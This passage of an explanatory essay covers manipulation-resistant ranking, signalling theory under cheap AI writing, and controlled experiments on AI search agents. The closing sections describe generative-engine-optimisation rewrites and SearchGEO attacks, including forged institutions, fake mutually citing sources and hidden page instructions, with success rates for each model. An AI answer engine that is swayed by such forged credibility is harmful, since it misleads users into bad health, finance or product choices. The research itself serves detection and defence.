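Brin and Page suggested a similar idea in 1998: the surfer could restart from one page or a chosen group of pages. They thought this could make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system deliberately. That holds for link farms, but not once a seed page sells links. Google seems to have adopted the idea. Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) write in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* that, to the best of their knowledge, Google has never ranked web results with the version of PageRank that gives every page points for existing.

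### Why a ranking needs somebody to trust

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that without hand-picked seeds, a very large class of formulas cannot resist farms. A Sybil is a fake identity, and the theorem covers any network in which members vouch for one another, whether they are web pages, traders or forum users. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, teaches the result from a textbook chapter that Friedman co-wrote.

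Let G be the network and let F be a reputation function, which gives every member v a score F_v(G). Two definitions come first.

- F is **symmetric** if scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on who the members are. Swapping the names around only swaps the scores around: F_σ(v)(σG) = F_v(G) for every relabelling σ.
- F is **rank-sybilproof** if nobody can move up by splitting into several identities. Suppose w is ahead of v, so F_v(G) < F_w(G). Then v may divide its incoming trust among as many identities as it likes, producing a new network G′, but none of those identities u may catch up with w. F_u(G′) ≥ F_w(G′) must never happen.

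The theorem is that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof. (A function that gives everybody the same score escapes, but it is useless.)

In the proof, the shop builds a complete copy of the web, including a fake newspaper and a fake hospital that link to each other. The new network consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function gives matching pages the same score, so the shop now owns a fake newspaper that scores exactly as high as the real one. Loiseau adds a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker can create only one extra identity.

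PageRank is symmetric, so the theorem covers it. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the same copying trick to show how much score a spammer can gain. Given two identical webs, any ranking must give at least half of the total score to one of them. If that one is the forgery, the spammer gets at least half of the total score without buying anything. The argument covers every ranking that doesn't use a list of trusted sites.

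Seed-based systems avoid this weakness because they are not symmetric. They start from a list that includes the real hospital but not its copy, however perfect. Loiseau gives two examples from the literature. Max-flow treats links as pipes and measures how much trust can flow from a starting member to each of the others. Fake identities cannot raise a member's own score, although the member may still overtake others. PathRank, which scores members by their shortest path from the starting member, prevents both. Any path to the identities a shop invents runs through the shop itself, so they cannot shorten the shop's own path. Kim describes today's PageRank as distance from a known good source, which sounds much more like these systems than like the 1998 formula.

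### The price of seeds

Using seeds makes rankings somewhat less accurate, mostly for honest newcomers. In the AltaVista test, more than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave all of them a score of zero, good or bad. A capable doctor's new website would also start at zero.

The choice of seeds also biases the ranking. If the surfer always restarts from one trusted page, that page gets at least 15% of all the score on the web, usually far more than it should, and its neighbours also score too high. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* proposes ranking the web separately from each of several trusted pages, keeping the lowest score each page gets, and rescaling. This reduces the distortion, but with k starting pages, the guaranteed resistance to spam can be lower by a factor of about 3k. The proof also assumes that a random surfer's position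 soon stops depending on where the walk began. *Topical TrustRank* addresses small seed sets that leave much of the web uncovered and seeds that favour some communities over others. It calculates trust separately for each subject, so that a page counts for more on topics where it is trusted.

Resisting spam also takes labour. Gyöngyi and colleagues spent weeks on their manual checks. Farach-Colton and colleagues include upkeep in their theory. They measure spam resistance as the least an attacker must pay for each unit of score, and note that no ranking resists spam if the ranker makes no effort to detect sites that spammers have taken over.

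Keeping the algorithm secret is an easier defence. According to Christiano's *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), many reputation systems are open to manipulation and are protected only by secret algorithms, low stakes or outside information about malicious users. Christiano compares this situation to cryptography before it had a proper theory, and presents a system with a proven guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions. Google keeps its weights secret but also uses trusted sites, so it would still have some protection if the weights leaked.

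### When newspapers and forums are the seeds

A search engine that treats newspapers as seeds is not symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem does not apply to it. The guarantees for seed-based systems do not cover it either. Farach-Colton and colleagues assume that a spammer can acquire ordinary sites at a price but never a trusted one, and that only a site's owner can change its links. Their model does not allow for an invented liver specialist who gets into a newspaper and so gains a link from it without acquiring the site.

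The theorem has an analogy in the newsroom, where a reporter choosing whom to quote runs a small reputation system. If the reporter judges strangers by the quality of their emails, their profile pages and their earlier press mentions, an impostor can copy all of these, just as the shop copied the web. If four real doctors answer a request for comment and a link builder sends in sixteen equally convincing invented ones, a reporter who picks at random will quote a fake four times out of five. The analogy is imperfect because reporters do not apply a fixed formula and may already know some of the doctors. A reporter can break the symmetry by looking a doctor up in the medical register and then ringing the hospital's own switchboard, because the register and the hospital are seeds that the impostor cannot copy.

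Forums fit the theorem more directly. If anyone can open an account and all votes count the same, the forum is symmetric, and fake accounts can push a post to the top. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes one defence, which requires some computing time or a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups) for each new account. This makes fake accounts harder to create, but not impossible. A forum that counts only the votes of members its moderators know is using those members as seeds, with the usual drawback that it ignores knowledgeable newcomers.

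Gyöngyi and colleagues would have accepted the newspaper as a seed and rejected the forum. They chose as seeds only sites where an identifiable authority, such as a government body, university or company, controlled the contents. They also excluded 22 hosts of personal pages from their evaluation because each had too many writers to be classed as good or bad as a whole. Their seed rule depends on who controls a site, not on how carefully its publisher checks sources, so a newspaper that quotes invented doctors would still qualify.

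### What generative AI changes in these models

Generative AI lowers the cost of producing the k supporting pages. At the 50 cents an article that content farms once paid, 1,000 pages cost $500. If a language model writes them for a cent each, they cost $10, and the target still scores 460 under the 1998 formula. The saving is a smaller share of the total if the farmer gives every page its own domain to look independent. At, say, $10 a domain, the total falls only from $10,500 to $10,010.

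Copying text was free long before language models, but Google groups near-identical pages, so 1,000 copies of an article might count as one. A language model can write 1,000 different articles that make the same claims. Farach-Colton and colleagues already assumed that a spammer could create any number of pages for free, so their proofs still hold. Language models have brought real spammers closer to that assumption.

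Personas matter more, because they affect leakage. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina treated leakage as "fairly independent of the spammer's efforts", reasoning that a spammer can do little more than struggle to get many outside links. Software that invents experts and writes their emails makes those links easier to get. Suppose one email in 200 leads to a link like the one from the newspaper page with a score of 1,000. Then 1,000 emails would bring in five links, which would add 306 to the target's score, as much as 667 supporting pages. Under TrustRank, the supporting pages would add nothing by themselves, while links from a trusted newspaper would keep their value. A search engine that defends itself with seeds therefore gives forgers more reason to deceive reporters than to build farms.

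Easily produced personas also help with what Loiseau calls whitewashing, where someone misbehaves, drops the identity and returns under a new one. The standard remedy is an entry fee large enough to make starting again unattractive. The effort of producing a name, a portrait and a biography used to act as a small fee, but AI has removed almost all of that effort.

A language model could have read those 1,250 candidate sites in an afternoon, so search engines can now inspect more seeds, but the number of hospitals and universities they can trust stays the same. Total trust in TrustRank can also never exceed 1, and a seed that links to more pages gives each of them less, so forgers gain mostly by taking trust that would have gone to other sites. In the four-page web, the shop's single newspaper link cut the hospital's trust from 0.50 to 0.17.

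## Theory: what happens when a costly signal becomes cheap

Links depend on what other people do, but much of what makes a page look expert comes from its author, such as the detail in a review or the polish of the prose. Google wants its raters to look for this kind of effort. Economists have a model of when such effort reveals something about the author, and its condition is more exact than the effort being costly.

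### Spence's job applicants

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. The employer can see signals, such as education, which applicants can change, and indices, such as age, which they cannot. Spence's critical assumption is that a signal costs able people less than it costs others. Otherwise everyone acquires the same amount of it and the employer learns nothing from it.

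In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everybody else. The first group gets no education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the second group gets y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* lies between 1 and 2. Experience then confirms the employer's belief that workers with at least y* units are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1, so the belief persists. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but it still lets the employer sort the applicants perfectly.

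### A product review with prices attached

The same reasoning applies to reviews of a home blood-pressure monitor. One reviewer, the tester, has used the monitor for a month, while the other, the impostor, has never touched one. The signal is the number of first-hand details in the review, such as a reading taken next to the clinic's machine or a photograph of a cuff that slips. A search engine ranks reviews with at least y* details higher, and the higher position is worth an extra $100 in sales commission. All prices in this example are invented.

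Each detail costs the tester $4 to write down and the impostor $10 to make up plausibly, with a faked photograph. The impostor stays out if 10 × y* is more than $100, and the tester takes part if 4 × y* is less than $100, so any threshold y* from 11 to 24 details separates them. At 15 details, the tester spends $60 and keeps $40, while the impostor would spend $150 to earn $100.

Now suppose AI writing and image tools make faking cheaper while the tester works as before. With the threshold at 15, the impostor profits once a detail costs less than $6.67. The search engine can respond by requiring more details, but only for a while.

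| Impostor's cost per detail | Fewest details that keep the impostor out | What they cost the tester | What the tester keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 11 | $44 | $56 |
| $8 | 13 | $52 | $48 |
| $6 | 17 | $68 | $32 |
| $5 | 21 | $84 | $16 |
| $4 | 26 | $104 | Nothing, so the tester leaves |
| $0.50 | 201 | $804 | Nothing, so the tester leaves |

The signal stops working altogether when the impostor's cost falls to $4, the same as the tester's, because any requirement that deters the impostor then deters the tester too.

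So the signal depends on the gap between the two reviewers' costs. If AI had cut both to a tenth, $1 and $0.40, thresholds from 101 to 249 details would still separate the reviewers, though hardly anyone would read reviews that long. Spence similarly notes that a signal needs enough possible levels in the right range. If workers could buy only one or three units of education, one unit would not set the stronger group apart, and three would cost that group too much.

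The size of the reward also matters. At the original prices and with 15 details, impostors profit once a better position is worth more than $150. The same rule might therefore work for reviews of bicycle bells but fail for reviews of credit cards.

Suppose the impostor's cost has fallen to $0.50 a detail, half of all detailed reviews are fake, and the search engine marks down every detailed review until the better position is worth only $50. The impostor still spends $7.50 on 15 details. A tester who works by hand would have to spend $60 and gives up. Most of the remaining detailed reviews are then by impostors, and detail becomes a reason for suspicion. If testers instead adopt the same tools and their cost drops to $1 a detail, everybody writes detailed reviews and the details no longer distinguish testers from impostors, though leaving them out would still look bad. Spence also described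 this last outcome in hiring, where employers can keep requiring a qualification that conveys no information and applicants can keep rationally acquiring it.

In Spence's model, an employer eventually sees how each new worker performs and revises its beliefs about what the signal indicates. A search engine rarely finds out whether someone who reviewed a monitor owned it, so it may keep rewarding a signal for much longer after the signal stops indicating expertise.

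Some signals are so expensive to acquire that they behave like indices. Spence's example is home ownership, which lenders can treat as a fixed fact about a borrower because nobody buys a house just to get a loan. A medical degree is similar, since few people would go through medical school just to sell liver supplements. But a search engine reads a claim that the author has the degree, which anyone can write.

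### Adapting to a published rule

Unlike Spence's employer, who has beliefs about applicants, a search engine has a rule, often fitted to data, which publishers study. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant.

1. The Jury publishes a rule f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) anyone according to their features. It knows the correct answer h(x) for each person, or in the more realistic version only a sample of correct answers.
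2. The Contestant has features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y), choosing whatever makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant changes only if that costs less than 2.

The Jury wants the rule to give the correct answer after everyone has adapted, so its payoff is the probability that h(x) = f(Δ(x)), where Δ(x) is the set of features the Contestant ends up with.

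Hardt and colleagues start from the fact that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school chose pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, admission is worth 2 to a family, and each book costs 0.04 on the same scale. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get in. If the school requires 100 books, families who started with 51 get in. If it requires 149, it admits exactly the families who started with at least 100. But if the price of a book falls to a tenth, a family with no books can reach 149 for about 0.6, and the same rule admits everyone.

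Generative AI has similarly affected rules that assume writing takes work. Hardt and colleagues' method needs a roughly correct estimate of what changes cost. On spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were somewhat off. A tenfold fall in costs would make those estimates much less accurate.

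Even with the right costs, the best rule can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs of the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where c₁ depends only on the starting point x and c₂ only on the end point y. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find even a rule that is better than nearby rules.

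### Improving, gaming and the cost to honest people

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that break no rules but give someone an unintended advantage. The Jury in their model judges people by the features they started with, so every change counts as gaming. This is accurate when someone buys books and leaves them unread, but not when a pupil starts reading them. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) lists later work on how classification rules can encourage useful effort or draw on the causes of an outcome.

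Suppose the impostor could also buy the blood-pressure monitor for $30, use it, and write 15 true details at $4 each, for a total of $90. That is less than both the $150 cost of faking the details and the $100 reward. Before AI, the rule therefore gave the impostor a reason to test the monitor, and readers got a real review. Once AI cuts the cost of faking to $7.50, the impostor earns more under the same rule by faking the review.

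Stricter rules have a price too, and deserving people pay it. In the school example, a family with 100 books has to buy 49 more just to stay where it was. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of such costs the social burden:

B(f) = E[ b(x) | y = 1 ]

Here y = 1 for people who deserve to be accepted, and b(x) is the least a person with features x must spend to be accepted.

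Milli and colleagues assume that looking more deserving always costs something and looking less deserving costs nothing. Every rule is then equivalent to a cut-off on the probability that a person deserves a yes. If nobody adapts to the rule, the most accurate cut-off is 0.5. If people do adapt, accuracy rises up to some higher cut-off and then declines, while the burden on deserving people never falls as the cut-off rises. Any rule more accurate than the 0.5 cut-off therefore places a greater burden on them. The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as accuracy improves. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against this burden, which will often mean settling for less than the greatest possible accuracy.

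The monitor table also shows this effect. As faking gets cheaper, the tester's bill rises from $44 to $84, but the sorting gets no better. A good doctor with a small website is in the same position as the disadvantaged group, because each link or press mention is harder for the doctor to get than for a hospital.

### Copying last round's winner

Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy solves the problem, because a rule can leak and outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and colleagues study search as a contest between authors, and have examined what authors do when they don't know the rule.

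*CSP* (2025) presents a simulator for these contests and describes how they work. Each author starts with a document and wants it to rank highly for a given query. In every round, the authors edit their documents, see the new ranking and can read their rivals' pages before editing again.

Many simple scoring formulas have a single peak, so repeating a search term helps up to a point and then hurts. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) reports a result by Raifer and colleagues that when authors don't know where the peak is, there is an equilibrium in which they imitate the documents that ranked highest before. This strategy minimises regret, the most an author could lose by choosing wrongly. If pages that mention "blood pressure" four, nine and twenty times compete, and the one with nine wins, the other two move towards nine, even though twelve might score higher.

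Keeping the formula secret therefore gives limited protection, since anyone can see from the rankings what worked. Imitation also makes pages more alike in whatever the formula measures, so those measures become weaker evidence of who wrote them. The contest doesn't reward accuracy either; in *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024), an author's payoff is the number of queries for which their document ranks first.

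These models leave out fraud. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), like earlier work in this line, considers only edits that don't make a document worse, so it doesn't cover an invented liver specialist. But an impostor can imitate a top-ranked page as easily as an expert can, and a language model can do the rewriting in seconds.

### Cover letters on a freelance site

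Search engines don't publish the data needed to test this theory, but the hiring website Freelancer.com has provided relevant data. Employers there post one-off jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short proposal, much like a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

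A language model scored letters from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they addressed the particular job. Letters that a worker had pasted almost unchanged from an earlier application got no points for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. This time averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

In that period the letters largely fit Spence's theory. The same worker wrote a better-tailored letter when they spent longer on it, and hired workers who had spent longer on their letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Improving a letter by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $25.67, compared with an average bid of about $149.

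In the last months of the data, from late March 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85, and a letter's quality no longer predicted a five-star job. Letters written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.88 points, against 5.16 for letters before ChatGPT, and the AI-written letters that took more time tended to score lower. Scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but the difference no longer meant much.

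Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the earlier market and removed the letters from it. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, so employers as a group lost almost nothing. Galdin and Silbert concede that the direction of the change was predictable, because their model estimates ability largely from the effort workers put into their letters. The main finding is therefore the size of the change, which comes from a simulation.

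### Polished prose in science

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested a weaker signal, complex writing. They studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI help, they compared the words in each abstract with those in pre-2023 abstracts and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those earlier abstracts. Scientists who began using AI then posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository.

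The researchers measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

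This looks like the stage in the monitor example when detail becomes a reason for suspicion, but there are other explanations. Reviewers may dislike papers that sound like ChatGPT and give them lower scores, whatever the quality of the research. People with weak results may also have been quicker to use AI. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and their detector probably misses authors who edit AI text heavily. The data also predate today's much stronger models, which can contribute to the research as well as the wording.

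### What took the signal's place

People have usually found new signals when old ones failed, so the collapse of one might not matter for long. Galdin and Silbert's data from Freelancer.com give this objection some support. Employers there can see a worker's past jobs and reviews, which the site condenses into a reputation score. The value of a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation rose from $27.96 to $46.24 while the value of a better cover letter was falling.

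Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the site's AI writing tool on 19 April 2023 more closely, using 5.8 million applications over eight months. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private conversation with the employer) weakened by 52%, while the link between reputation and a callback strengthened by 22%. Wages and the shares of jobs that led to a hire and to completed work didn't visibly change.

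Crowding may explain part of the shift towards reputation. Galdin and Silbert counted an average of 29 applications per job before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and the site lists applicants mostly by reputation. An employer with 63 letters to read may stop near the top of the list. Crowding is less likely to explain Cui and colleagues' result, because they saw no large rise in applications.

It is harder to say whether reputation is a good replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers can see about a worker except the letter and the price, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. But that estimate depends on how their model infers ability. Their simpler figures are more favorable to reputation, which still predicted five-star work after ChatGPT, though about a fifth less strongly than before. We can't tell from the unchanged hiring rates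 either, because employers can fill the same number of jobs with worse workers.

The switch hurt newcomers, who have no reviews, and Cui and colleagues warn that employers may come to favour established workers over them. People who wrote their own letters also lost out. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, since employers could not be sure which letters were which.

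In science, nobody has yet measured a replacement for the weakened signal. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on an author's standing and institution, which would hurt the scientists AI had helped most, those writing in a second language. They also suggest using AI reviewers to check methods and claims. Their co-author Mathijs de Vaan says the next step is to find out whether AI can identify the more rigorous papers (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, 2026).

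Reputation could take over on Freelancer.com because the site itself keeps the record of workers' ratings. A worker has to finish paid work to earn a rating, unless they stage a job with an accomplice. Search engines can also fall back on reputation, and they already use site reputation and links this way. But no single company controls the record of reputation on the web. A seller of liver capsules can buy a defunct charity's domain or get an invented specialist into a newspaper without treating any patients.

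## Controlled experiments: how AI systems respond to forged credibility

Employers on Freelancer.com read the cover letters themselves, but an AI answer engine reads web pages for the user, so a forger has to get past the software before anyone sees the claim. Researchers can test how hard that is by altering one page in a set, keeping the question and the other pages the same, and comparing the results. This shows cause and effect more clearly than documents or court testimony can, though only for the models, questions and pages the researchers chose.

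### Software that rewards polish

Search systems find candidate pages partly with neural rankers, such as Google's RankEmbed, which score how close a passage is in meaning to the query. In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that neural rankers tended to put AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test on two collections of passages. They mixed human passages with rewrites by the language model Llama 2, ran the same queries over the mixture and scored how well each kind did. When only the top result was counted, on passages about scientific claims, a ranker called ANCE scored 15.3 out of 100 for human text and 24.7 for the rewrites. All four rankers favoured AI text on both collections.

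The preference comes from training. Xion and Nejdl also tested some rankers before any training on labelled examples. One of them, Contriever, scored 27.7 on human passages and 22.7 on the rewrites. After training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with relevant passages marked, it scored 24.0 on human passages and 31.0 on the rewrites. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 rankers on 14 collections. The five rankers that had learned mainly from relevance labels ranked AI text higher on all 14 collections, although nine of the 70 differences were too small to rule out chance.

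Huang and colleagues attribute rankers' preference for AI-written text to the relevance labels in the training data. The passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and their words are slightly more specific. AI-written text has the same two traits, so a ranker can learn to score predictable, specific prose highly whether or not it answers the query. Predictability is probably not the whole explanation. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, its correlation with the rankers' scores was only 0.02 to 0.03, and Xion and Nejdl's test of the idea gave results near chance. Whatever the trait is, rankers with learned weights have learned to favour it from past relevance judgements, and forgers who use a language model reproduce it without trying.

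The models that read retrieved pages also have weaknesses. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave five models conflicting paragraphs on yes-or-no questions and told them to use only the text. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features people value, such as scientific references. When shown a single paragraph, they could not express in words how convincing it was. Alaofi and colleagues (2024) found that adding a query's words to a passage could fool models that label passages as relevant or irrelevant. Other models may then be trained on those labels. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that when evidence was unreliable, models used it in their answers but their confidence did not reflect it.

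### Why two GEO experiments disagree

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) asked whether publishers could exploit any of this, and coined the term "generative engine optimisation". They collected 10,000 queries and kept 1,000 for testing, each with the text of its top five Google results. For each query they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways. They then gave all five pages to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations.

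Their main measure was a page's share of the answer. They counted the words in the sentences that cited the page and weighted each sentence by

e^(−p/n)

where p is the sentence's position and n is the length of the answer in sentences, so that early sentences counted for more. They then rescaled the results so that the shares of all five pages added up to 100. An unedited page averaged 19.3. Adding quotations raised that to 27.2, a gain of 41%, which is where the often repeated figure of "up to 40%" comes from. Adding statistics brought the share to 25.2 and adding references to 24.6. An authoritative tone made no significant difference, and stuffing the page with keywords lowered its share to 17.7.

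Marketers welcomed this, since quotations, figures and references are easy to add. Readers would also take them as signs of expertise, but the rewriting model supplied them itself.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of edit on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku and found much weaker effects. It used more than 1,900 queries covering retail products, video games, books, news, debates and general web questions. Three of the 54 tests on GPT-4o-mini showed a statistically significant gain, the largest being about a third of a place in the order of citations. No edit helped significantly with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics, one of the best edits in the original study, moved pages down by about half a place on web questions and 0.8 of a place on debates.

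Much of the disagreement arises because Aggarwal and colleagues measured a page's share of the answer's words, while Puerto and colleagues measured how early the answer first cited the page. Suppose an answer has ten sentences of equal length, and the second page it cites supports the fourth and fifth. If a rewrite leads the page to support the sixth as well, its share of the words rises from 20% to 30%, a relative gain of 50%. It is still the second page cited, so its score on Puerto and colleagues' measure does not change.

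Puerto and colleagues also argue that the original results support their own, because the scores fall once Aggarwal and colleagues adjust for position. The fall is tiny, though: adding quotations raised a page's score by 43% on word count alone and by 41% after the adjustment. But that is roughly what we would expect if the edited page got more words and stayed in the same position, so the two sets of results may well be compatible. The better measure for a supplement company depends on the answer it wants to appear in. Coming first matters when someone asks which capsule to buy, but having its own paragraph may be worth more in a long explanation of liver disease.

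In Puerto and colleagues' experiment, a page's position in the model's input had a larger effect than its wording. In the retail test, the model cited a page 2.77 places earlier when they moved it to the front of the input, compared with 0.36 places earlier for the best rewrite. An engine that feeds its model pages in ranked order would therefore give high-ranking pages an advantage in citations too, so links and site reputation would still matter.

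Gains also shrank as more pages adopted the same edit, because only one page can be cited first. Similarly, when Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. They welcomed this as help for small publishers who cannot compete for links. The edit would help a capable doctor's new website, but it would also help a new website that invented its doctor.

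Later work casts doubt on whether the original edits still do anything. Bajemon and Rochet, who work for the vendor TW3 Partners (Citead), retested the three strongest edits on ten families of recent models in *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026). They compared each edited page with a copy that had neutral filler of the same length, so that extra length alone could not help. A 40% gain on a one-fifth share would have been about 8 percentage points, but none of the edits produced a gain in the pooled results, and the largest change was a fall of about one point. Their measure was much like the original one, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain the difference from the original results. The newer models, the control for length and the use of fixed blocks of text instead of a model's rewrite of the page could all have contributed, and nobody has separated their effects.

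Tailored rewriting still works, at least on some systems. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it by publishing product pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of one product with the same specifications and nearly the same price, consisting of an original and five rewrites, each by a different method. ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok were asked to rank the six. The version rewritten with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text according to how a model ranks it, came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance. The version with added statistics came first for between 5% and 11%.

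These wins depended on details unrelated to the product. The three systems agreed on the best version for only 49% to 66% of brands. On Gemini, CORE won 82.5% of the time when the researchers shuffled the links, but only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders. A Claude model that read the same text without web access ranked CORE last on average and most often chose the original.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the numbers in the rewritten descriptions matched the specifications. Software flagged 86 of 400 descriptions, including all 80 from the method that adds statistics. The instructions for that method allow made-up figures. When the researchers moved flagged products to the bottom, the method never came first again. This check depends on having the seller's specifications, and there is no equivalent for advice about liver disease.

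### One forged institution or several agreeing strangers

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an answer recommends what a page is selling, whereas GEO studies mostly measure whether the answer mentions the page. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each paired with a product or service that an imagined attacker wants to promote. The researchers ran each of 13 models on every question with six kinds of attack and one clean search, for 308 cases per model. The success rates below cover the 264 attacks per model and exclude the clean runs.

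The models searched through a stand-in for Google that returned real, saved results. In an attack, the stand-in replaced either the top result or the top three with forged ones. Later searches unrelated to the attack returned ordinary results. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write the forged pages, modelled on real pages for the same question, and people then reviewed the forged pages to remove giveaways.

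Three of the six attacks exploited the difference between what people and software see, for instance by hiding text in a page's code. These rarely worked, averaging between 0.3% and 2.4%. The other three forged credibility:

- a single page from an apparently official institution;
- three pages of different types, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, that seem to reach the same conclusion independently;
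- three pages that cite one another, with an authority, a review that refers to it and a forum post that refers to both.

| Model | All six attacks | One forged institution | Three seemingly independent sources | Three sources citing one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
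| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

Each figure for a single kind of attack is based on 44 attempts, so one answer changes it by 2.3 points, and small differences between models mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Models from the same company also differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the target, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in one attack out of eight. Chen and colleagues warn that people who use a cheaper model may be getting less protection without knowing it.

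Agreement between sources persuaded the models more than a single authority did. In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the most easily deceived model, Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same institutional page two or three times made almost no difference. Adding different sources that agreed raised the success rate from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Moving three sources up or down the list of results had no significant effect. Puerto and colleagues' finding about position concerns which page an answer cited first, whereas Chen and colleagues measured whether the product was recommended at all.

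Counting distinct sources normally makes sense, because agreement among independent sources is better evidence than one source repeating a claim. The method fails when one person wrote all the sources. This is Cheng and Friedman's problem in a new setting. A model that judges each page by its contents cannot distinguish three real authors from three invented ones, just as a symmetric ranking cannot distinguish the web from a copy of it.

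The models were also better at resisting hidden instructions than hidden false evidence. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time, while false evidence hidden in the same place succeeded 18.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to recognise planted instructions, but forged credibility contains none. The model draws its own conclusion from the false evidence.

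A failed attack could still change the answer. Chen and colleagues had a judge score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's goal. Of the attacks that used the three mutually citing sources and failed to win a recommendation, 15% still moved the answer by 0.3 or more. Asking a model to review its own answer helped little. Across 189 successful attacks in consumer technology, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average, while an outside judge rated the same answers at 0.30.

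### Partial defences and excessive suspicion

Chen and colleagues tried two defences on three of the weaker models. The first was a written warning, based on published security guidance, that told the model to examine its sources and cross-check claims. It lowered the overall success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

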